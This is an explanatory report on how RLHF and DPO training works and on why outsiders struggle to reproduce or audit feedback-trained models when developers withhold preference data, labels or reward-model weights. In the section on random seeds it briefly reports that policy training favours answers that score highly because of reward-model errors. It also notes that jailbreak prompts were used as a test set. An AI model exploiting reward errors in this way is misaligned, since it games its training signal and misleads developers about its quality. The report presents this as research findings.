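# Reproducing and auditing feedback-trained AI models when the training data is withheld

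## How models are trained on human feedback, and what could be published

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of what it does. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on language models, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. It is useful because nobody can write a formula for a tactful or clear answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Preference data consists of records of these choices, each with the prompt and the answers. The people who make the choices, usually for pay, are called labellers.

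Developers often publish code, a paper or even the finished model but withhold the preference data. How much an outsider can then check depends on what each piece does in training.

### The training steps

Training starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, largely corrects this. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer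 trains the model to predict these demonstrations token by token.

Developers next have the fine-tuned model produce several answers to the same prompt and ask a labeller which is better. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the label marks only the better of the answers shown, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces let labellers grade the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but developers have usually reduced these grades to a simple choice between answers before training.

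The developer then turns the choices into a score. They take a copy of the fine-tuned model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The result is the reward model. It takes in a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, who rebuilt an early OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, give the loss, which is the quantity that training drives down:

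loss = − average of log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The average is over all pairs in the preference data. "Chosen" is the answer the labeller picked, "rejected" is the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a large positive difference gives almost 1. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to the other depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing.

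In an example of Lambert's, a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run. Suppose the reward model scores the warm reply 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5 (invented numbers), and the labeller picks the warm one. The chosen reply's score minus the other's is 1, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss on this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller had picked the blunt reply, the difference would be −1, the probability σ(−1), or 0.27, and the loss 1.31. Training pushes the chosen reply's score up relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the reply the labeller rejected. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the push is strongest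 when the model is confidently wrong.

Real scores can be about this size. One of the reward models that Huang and colleagues trained gave a summary a score of 0.65. They took that score from the model's output at the special token that marks the end of the answer, and ignored the outputs at earlier tokens, which are nearly always negative. Someone who had the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but read the score at the wrong token would get a meaningless number.

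In the last step the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the model that will face users. It writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. No labeller takes part. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000, without any human labels, for this stage. The policy's reward has two parts:

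reward = r(x, y) − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The starting model is the fine-tuned model before this step. The divergence, in full the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. For a single answer, developers estimate it as log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y in reply to x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. They multiply this estimate by β to get the penalty, which they subtract from the reward. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write the warm reply, then log 20 is about 3, the penalty is 0.3, and the reward falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

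The penalty is used because the reward model learned from answers like the starting model's, so its scores for very different text may be worthless. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, describes two ways to set β, either holding it constant or varying it during training to keep the divergence near a target. Anyone repeating the work needs to know which method was used.

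Developers can also repeat the process. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the experiment that Huang and colleagues later reproduced, labellers compared summaries from several sources, including the current policy. The researchers could then retrain the reward model, followed by the policy. A finished data set may therefore contain several rounds of labels, each on a different model's answers.

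### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same result by a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the penalized reward above: the policy that maximizes it gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for r gives β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels on subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt, which is all the loss ever does. So the log ratio can stand in for r in the reward-model loss, and the developer trains the policy on the preference data directly. What remains is an implicit reward:

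implicit reward = β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

In the example of the two replies, if β is 0.1 and the trained model is 8 times as likely as the starting model to write the warm reply and a quarter as likely to write the blunt one, the implicit rewards are 0.21 and −0.14. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers the warm reply is then 59%. Anyone with β and both sets of weights can calculate the implicit reward for any answer. If a developer publishes a DPO-trained model but withholds the starting model, outsiders can't do this calculation.

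### Labels from judges, rubrics and checkers

The labels described so far come from people, but much of the feedback in current training does not. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course that accompanies the book, describes AI feedback, in which a language model picks the better answer, as having become the default. One reason is cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs from $1 to more than $10 per prompt, and an AI preference less than a cent. An early large-scale case was Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, in which the judging model sees the two answers along with a principle from a written list.

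Developers still use human labellers, though. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that nobody outside knows the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models. He also passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. If that holds, a large data set partly averages out human labellers' mistakes but not an AI judge's bias, which recurs throughout the data.

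Automatic checkers provide a different kind of feedback. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a developer who checks correctness must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length. Checkers can also produce preference pairs. In Lambert's example, the developer asks for a short goldfish poem twice, first requiring every sentence to start with the letter g and then without that constraint, and records the first poem as chosen and the second as rejected.

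For open-ended tasks, a judging model can check an answer against a rubric, one criterion at a time. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often specific to one prompt. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on essay scoring, defines the reward as the total weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Lambert prints a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts, with five hard rules (exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period, and so on) and five looser principles. If each rule has a weight of 2 and each principle a weight of 1, an answer that meets every rule and three of the principles scores 13/15, or 0.87.

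*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the largest departure from usual practice. DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model and kept rule-based checkers for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it wrote rubric-guided training data and used the policy network as the judge, with what the report calls "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". There is therefore no separate reward model to publish. DeepSeek trained several specialist models this way, then distilled them into one, so even the final weights are probably not those of the judge that scored the outputs. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of similar criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, three other Chinese model families, and notes that developers often document them only partly.

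In this report, feedback data therefore includes the human choices, the rubrics, the judging model and its prompt, and the checkers.

### What a developer can publish

According to Lambert's chapter on preference data, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Developers could still publish some of this material without the rest.

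| Piece | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| Prompts | See which tasks the training covered, and collect new answers and labels for the same tasks |
| Answers | Put the same comparisons to new labellers or to an AI judge |
| Labels | Retrain the reward model (given the prompts and answers) and search the judgements for errors and biases |
| Labeller instructions, rubrics and judge prompts | Learn what the developer asked for, and brief new labellers or judges in the same way |
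| Labeller demographics | Ask whose preferences the data represent, and recruit a similar group |
| Code and settings | Run the same procedure on substitute data, and find choices that the paper leaves out |
| Reward-model weights | Score any answer to any prompt, and so test directly what the reward model favours |
| Policy weights | Run the model, inspect its internals and train it further |
| Documentation | Learn what the developer claims about the data, the intended use and the test results |

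Documentation includes research papers and model cards, in which developers describe a model's training, intended use and test results. Long model cards are called system cards. The documentation may not match the code. For example, Huang and colleagues found that the paper on OpenAI's summarization experiment gives one formula for the random starting values of the reward model's last layer, while the code uses another.

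A preference record can also hold more than a prompt, two answers and a label. In the data from that experiment, which OpenAI released, each record names the models that wrote the two summaries and the batch it came from, and sometimes includes the labeller's confidence. Huang and colleagues used these fields to count 47 different pairings of source models in the training portion and 241 in the test portion. The reward model was therefore tested on many kinds of comparison that were not in its training data, which the texts and choices alone would not have shown. When an AI judge labels the data, its exact version matters in much the same way as the demographics of human labellers.

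### Reproduction, replication, audit and access

A reproduction runs the original code on the original data to check whether it gives the reported result. A replication tests the same claim with new code, new data or both. Researchers use the words loosely. Huang and colleagues, for example, call their work a reproduction, but by these definitions it is a replication, because they wrote their pipeline from scratch and trained a different family of models, Pythia, on OpenAI's comparisons. When a developer withholds the labels, a full reproduction is impossible. A replication is still possible, but a failed one is hard to interpret, since different labellers, different answers or a bug in the new code could each explain the failure.

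An audit is an investigation of a model by people who did not train it. It aims to answer a stated question, such as whether a reward model prefers longer answers regardless of content. Auditors with black-box access can only send prompts and read answers. Auditors with white-box access can inspect the model's weights and its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Auditors with data access can read and search the training data, in full or as a sample.

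These kinds of access can't be ranked from least to most. Someone who downloads a model's weights has white-box access but may never see the training records, and an inspector could read the records at a company's offices without getting a copy of the weights. Access can also differ within one pipeline. A company may let anyone query its policy but give no outsider access to the reward model. An auditor with only black-box access can't compute DPO's implicit reward, because the calculation requires the probability of a given answer under two models, and the auditor sees only the text that one of them generates.

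## What developers have released and what they have kept

OpenAI released the comparisons used to train its 2020 summarization model, so Huang and colleagues could train new reward models on them. Two years later, the company described InstructGPT's preference data in detail but did not release it. By 2025 it had largely stopped describing such data. For o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, OpenAI did not disclose where its human-generated data came from or what instructions it gave the people who produced it.

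*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored what 13 companies disclose about their main models. The 2025 rows of this table draw on its results.

| Release | Prompts, answers and labels | Labellers and instructions | Code | Weights | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization model (2020) | Released | Batch, and sometimes the labeller's confidence, recorded with each choice | Released | One checkpoint (saved set of weights) with 1.3 billion parameters | Paper |
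| InstructGPT (2022) | Withheld | Hiring described; instructions for the final evaluation released | Withheld | Withheld | Paper, model card, sample outputs |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | System card |
| Claude 4 (2025) | Withheld | Welfare standards disclosed; vendors, pay and instructions withheld | Withheld | Withheld | System card |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 (2025) | Withheld, apart from the total size of the training data | Little disclosed about how the companies acquired data | Incomplete | Released | Papers or model cards |
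| IBM Granite 3.3 (2025) | Public data sets named; IBM's own data sets withheld | No new human-generated data, according to IBM | Released | Released | Technical paper |

In the 2025 rows, the data column covers all training data because Wan and colleagues don't score preference data separately. They don't score the release of reward models either, so the weights in those rows are the policy's.

### InstructGPT

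Ouyang and colleagues describe their prompts in enough detail to show what an outsider would have to replace. They used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, plus others for the reward model and for reinforcement learning. Most came from customers of OpenAI's API, which lets other people's software query a model. Labellers wrote some of the prompts for the demonstrations and the reward model, but the reinforcement-learning prompts all came from customers. More than 96% of the data was in English. Someone repeating the work could hire similar labellers but could not obtain these customers' requests, and a different mix of requests would teach the reward model about different tasks.

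The answers that labellers ranked would be just as hard to replace, because nobody else can generate the same kind without the weights of the models that produced them. Most came from OpenAI's fine-tuned models, and some from models it had already trained with PPO. The number of comparisons also cannot be worked out from the prompt counts. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so the 33,000 reward-model prompts could yield anything from about 200,000 pairs to 1.2 million.

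The labels came from about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. It chose them with a test of how well they spotted harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Even if OpenAI released every prompt and answer, new labellers who agreed with them at the same rate would change more than a quarter of the labels.

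Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their main result depended on the particular labellers whose choices had trained the model. They hired a second group from the same sources, without the screening test, and used none of its judgements for training. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from, about as often as the original labellers did. So the result doesn't seem to depend on using the original labellers as judges. But GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, and many different reward models could probably produce a policy that beats it. The check therefore gives little idea of how much a reward model trained on the second group's choices would differ from the original.

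The reward model also affected the first step of training. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 16 passes through the data, then used the reward model's scores on a validation set to choose which version to keep. An outsider who had all 13,000 demonstrations still could not repeat that choice without the reward model.

OpenAI's public repository for the project fills few of these gaps. Its contents page, *InstructGPT* (2022), lists a model card, sample outputs and two sets of labelling instructions, but no data, training code or weights. One set of instructions is for labelling toxic text, and the other is for the final evaluation, in which contractors judged the finished models. Neither covers the comparisons used to train the reward model. One of the paper's main results is that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the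 time on customers' prompts, but the repository does not include those answers. Its samples come from public benchmarks.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, tracks how much companies disclose about their large general-purpose models. It has 100 indicators, each a question worth one point, with written criteria for a satisfactory answer. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release.

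Two researchers score each company independently. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions and settled the disagreements by discussion. Companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. The researchers score what a company discloses and do not inspect its data.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies did worst at disclosing the resources that go into a model, averaging 9.2 points out of 34.

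The fall reflects changes in the indicators as well as in companies' conduct. Only nine of the 2025 indicators are the same as in 2024. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging old ones, in several cases with stricter criteria. In earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point with an incomplete description of what its model can do. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimized the model for after pretraining.

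The companies in the Index also changed. Four of the 13 were new, and all four scored below the average: DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, and the fall would be roughly half as large. That average is still not directly comparable with 2024's, because five companies from 2024 had dropped out.

Fewer companies also cooperated in 2025. In 2024 the researchers had asked companies to write their own reports, and those that did disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The share that agreed to write one fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2025). The researchers compiled reports on six companies themselves, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own the year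 before. A company could therefore lose points by declining to write a report, even if its other publications were as detailed as before.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs gave figures for its computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta did submit a report, and its score fell 29 points under the same new criteria that lowered Amazon's by 2.

The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian business magazine article from October 2026, treated it as current and advised caution because the criteria had changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in transparency, but this is probably not independent evidence, because a summary of that report, Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), gives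 the same averages of 58 and 40.

### What system cards disclose about human feedback

Twelve of the indicators deal with how a company acquired its training data, and companies earned 31% of these points on average. Three of the twelve concern data that people create or label for the model, including human choices between answers. To earn these three points, a company has to name its main suppliers and disclose the instructions it provided, what the workers earn, where they live and what protections they have.

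OpenAI earned one of the twelve points, for describing its web crawler. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the only mention of human data that OpenAI offered, a phrase in the o3 system card about information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The entries on suppliers, instructions and working conditions all read "Not disclosed". The quoted phrase does not establish whether the trainers compared answers or only wrote demonstrations.

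Anthropic disclosed somewhat more about Claude 4. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes passages from the 2025 system card in which the company lists data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in among its sources. Anthropic states there that workers on data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which confirms that people choose between answers. The company also mentions welfare standards for the firms that supply these workers.

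Beyond that, Anthropic said only that its human-generated data came from internal teams and outside vendors, and called further details proprietary. It did not name the vendors or disclose what the workers earned. The researchers gave it no point for instructions either. Anthropic had published labelling instructions in earlier work on RLHF, but it was unclear whether the company still used them. Someone replicating the training could use those older instructions, but they might then cause a difference in the results. Anthropic also did not disclose the size of its data or which models generated the synthetic part, so an outsider can't tell how many human choices there were or the ratio of human choices to AI-generated labels.

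Anthropic seems to have kept to this approach in 2026. ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, an entry on a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, summarizes a passage in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. According to the summary, Anthropic requires fair pay and safe working conditions through its contracts with the platforms that supply its workers, not through contracts with individual workers. A language model wrote the summary and nobody checked it against the card, so it is weak evidence of the exact wording. Even if the summary is accurate, the requirement does not reveal the actual wage, which answers the workers preferred, or what Anthropic asked them to look for.

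### Open weights without the feedback data

Companies that publish their weights do not always disclose more about their data. Of the five such companies in the Index, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. Those three disclosed how much training data they used but not the mix of languages or subjects, and they gave outsiders neither access to the data nor enough detail to replicate it. AI21 Labs earned 92% of the points for disclosing how it acquired its data but none for disclosing the data's properties, so even a company that explains its sources well may not reveal how much it took from them.

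IBM was also the only company in the Index to release code that lets others train and run its model. More broadly, developers in 2025 offered notable models mostly through APIs and rarely shared their training code, according to Help Net Security's summary.

Lambert's observation that no open model has come with fully open human preference data still held in 2026, and developers also withhold other training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the account of training data called for in the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, a body that sets standards for open-source software. Among other things, the definition calls for a list of all public training data and all data available from third parties, with directions for obtaining it. Mozilla did not report on preference data separately, so some of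 these releases may have fallen short only because of their web text. Mozilla's chief technology officer describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which included its model's weights, data and training code, but he does not specify whether the data included human preferences.

IBM comes closest to full disclosure among the large companies in the Index, but its perfect score on data does not mean that outsiders can see any human feedback. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company gets all three points for human-generated data because it stated that it had not acquired any new such data, and so had no instructions or working conditions to disclose. (A company can also earn the point for working conditions by stating that it does not know them.) IBM did use synthetic data, in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to train behaviours such as following instructions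 and avoiding harm. It named the five models that generated this data, which gives anyone trying to replicate the training a starting point.

Human judgements could still have reached IBM's model by other routes. A developer that trains on an existing public set of preferences counts it as public data, and the indicator for public data requires it to name only its five largest sources. IBM's five are collections of web pages and code, and a set of preferences would almost certainly be too small to be among them. IBM also licenses data from Scale, presumably the company that supplied some of InstructGPT's labellers, but does not specify in its answer what kind of data this is.

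IBM earned the point for "data replicability" without publishing the data sets it curated itself. Its technical paper links to the public data sets IBM used, and the criteria require nothing for data that a company develops internally. A developer could therefore link to every public data set it used, keep all of its own preference data private and still earn the point.

One outside firm, the auditing company Schellman, received direct access to IBM's training data while checking IBM's compliance with ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. IBM has not given the public the same access, citing the licences on some of the data.

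## Why code and documentation do not determine the reward model

Suppose a developer publishes its reward model's training code, settings, prompts, both answers to each prompt and the instructions to labellers, withholding only the labels and the weights. The loss compares the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, so outsiders must decide which answer in each pair to treat as chosen before they can run the code. The code runs whichever answers they choose, but different choices produce different reward models. Some differences between reward models don't affect the policy, but others reverse what it learns.

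### Differences that do not matter

Several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even if the data is unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this partial identifiability. The ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that someone who only wants the best policy can use any reward function that has the same best policies as the true one.

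Preference data always leaves one harmless ambiguity of this kind. The loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so it does not change if every answer to one prompt gains 5 points and every answer to another gains 2. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the altered reward as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same too. In their formula for that policy, adding C(x) multiplies the figure for every answer by the same e^(C(x)/β), and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one cancels it.

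The constants do matter to anyone who compares scores across prompts or reward models. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the median score of several reward models, which means little if each model has its own constants, so they added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

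*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a harmless shift and a harmful one in the same reward model. When the model scored identical answers under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute, the score was on average about 0.24 higher under the white or male prompt. This constant difference has no effect on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave a bonus to answers tailored to the prompt they were scored under. GRPO responds to that bonus, so it would train the policy to answer differently depending on the demographic attribute.

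### The same code with different labellers

Changing who labels the data can reverse which reply the reward model scores higher. Suppose the user who is panicking about a presentation could get a warm reply, A, or a blunt reply, B. One group of labellers prefers A 90% of the time and another prefers it only 20% of the time (invented numbers). If the first group supplies 70% of the labels, the share of labels for A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. The loss is lowest when the reward model predicts this share, which happens when A scores higher than B by log(0.69/0.31), or 0.80. If the first group supplies only 30% of the labels, A's share falls to 41% and the loss is lowest when A scores 0.36 lower than B.

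The code and instructions are the same in both cases, yet the higher score moves from A to B. The switch happens when the group that likes A supplies about 43% of the labels. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the odds that the policy writes A rather than B by e^(difference/β):

| Labels from the group that likes A | Labels for A | A's score minus B's | Odds of A multiplied by (β = 0.3) | Odds of A multiplied by (β = 0.05) |
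|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | 0.80 | 14 | e^16, about 8.9 million |
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 | 0.30 | e^−7.3, about 0.0007 |

Real training stops well short of the figures in the last column. Developers run it for a limited number of steps, and the policy learns only from answers it writes itself, so it learns little more once it almost never writes B. But the direction of the change is the same at any β. With β at 0.3 and a starting model equally likely to write either reply, the best policy would choose A over B 94% of the time under one mix of labellers and 23% under the other.

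*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this problem hidden context. The term covers anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is, what criterion they had in mind or whether they were careless. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The company trains the chatbot on users' choices, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

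Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the reward model gives a lower score to responses that mention it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. If the labels were published, outsiders could retrain the reward model, but they still would not know how much each choice mattered to the person who made it.

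Comparisons can fall short even if labellers never disagree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat training as a way of choosing which of a pretrained model's existing skills to apply to each query. They assume unlimited, error-free comparisons. They show that for any pretrained model and training algorithm, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of skills. This is a worst-case result and does not establish how often developers have such a goal.

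### Which answers and prompts were compared

The choice of answers to compare can also reverse a ranking, even if every labeller keeps the same opinions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labellers compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a labeller prefers it to the alternatives. (The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.)

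Suppose the panicking user could also get a third reply, C, which only lists breathing exercises. Half of the labellers rank the replies A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10% rank them A, C, B. If the developer collects only comparisons of A and B, A wins 60% of them, and the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. If the developer collects all three comparisons equally often, A also beats C 60% of the time, but B beats C 90% of the time, so B wins 65% of its comparisons overall and A wins 60%. The reward model that best fits these labels scores B about 0.15 higher than A, although 60% of labellers still prefer A to B.

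An outsider who has to generate new answers to a developer's prompts may get a different ranking of the original answers. Anyone replicating InstructGPT would have to do this.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when the labelling criterion changes. They used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic data set of comparisons between chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons, labellers picked the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers used the same method to train one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one. They also measured how often each model agreed with labellers about which of two answers was more helpful.

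| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with labellers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The two halves of the data differ in both their conversations and their criteria, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also didn't train chatbots against these reward models. Still, someone with the training code who didn't know which comparisons were used could not tell whether the model would score a harmful answer higher 4% of the time or 52%.

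The same researchers developed a way to detect hidden context. Their modified reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something other than the text influenced the labellers. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The method works without a record of which criterion each labeller used, but it requires the comparisons themselves, so outsiders can't use it on a data set that the developer withholds.

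### Mistakes in the labels

Labellers also make mistakes, but random mistakes do limited damage. If 10% of the labels in the 70/30 mix record the wrong answer at random, A still wins, but its share falls from 69% to 65% and its lead in score from 0.80 to 0.63. The effect on the best policy is the same as raising β from 0.05 to about 0.064. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if the random disturbances to labellers' judgements are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks answers by their average value to labellers. Mistakes are more harmful when they depend on the answer, for example if labellers overlook errors in long, confident replies.

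Many labels in real data look wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the comparisons in a different random order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the ten models gave the rejected answer a higher average score than the chosen one, even after training on the opposite label.

Other pairs were close to a tie. When one user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, both answers asked what kind of running or programme the user wanted, and their scores differed by an average of 0.0027. But when a user asked for a singer's home address, the refusal scored 9.16 higher than an answer that gave one.

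Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the original labellers on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest average differences, 54.4% of pairs with differences near zero and 16.4% of pairs with the lowest differences. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and reversing the labels in those tenths improved the models.

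This is good evidence that many of the labels are mistakes, but it doesn't show that all of them are. GPT-4 and the ten reward models may match the majority's preferences, in which case a minority's sincere choices would look like errors. In the 70/30 mix, the reward models would score A higher, so every label for B would count as suspicious. A developer who reversed all those labels would turn a 69% preference into a unanimous one. The published code might reveal the cleaning method, but outsiders could not work out which labels it changed without the data.

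### The same data with different random seeds

Even complete preference data does not determine the reward model exactly. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each version, using the same data but different seeds, which produced 25 reward models of each size.

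These reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. In the dialogue task, the 25 models of the largest size agreed with labellers 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The standard deviation was between 0.3 and 0.8 points across all three model sizes and both tasks with preference data.

The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers to a prompt. In the dialogue task, two of the largest models with different pretraining seeds picked the same answer only 43.6% of the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in the seed for reward training agreed 54.7% of the time. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time.

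Test accuracy misses these differences for two reasons. It measures only which of two answers scores higher, not by how much, though the margin determines how strongly the policy moves. It is also measured on ordinary answers, whereas policy training searches for the highest-scoring answers, including those that score highly because of reward model errors. When the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts, they gave their own choices an average score of 2.88. Reward models with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35. During reinforcement learning on the same task, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs increasingly diverged, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was small.

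The policies also showed patterns that were not obvious from the preference data. Only about 8% of answers in the dialogue data were lists, and lists were equally common among chosen and rejected answers. Yet three of the policies trained against individual reward models from five pretraining seeds wrote lists in roughly half of their answers, as did a policy trained on the average score of all five reward models. Averaging improved results overall but could not remove errors the models shared. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later methods, such as averaging the weights of several reward models, and still warns that individual models can inherit systematic biases.

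These reward models are small by current standards. The disagreement did not disappear as they grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it would persist in much larger ones. If it does, others could use a developer's full preference data to train reward models with the same test accuracy, but those models would not necessarily produce the same policy. To identify the reward model the developer actually used, they would need its weights.

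### How far instructions and statistics can replace the labels

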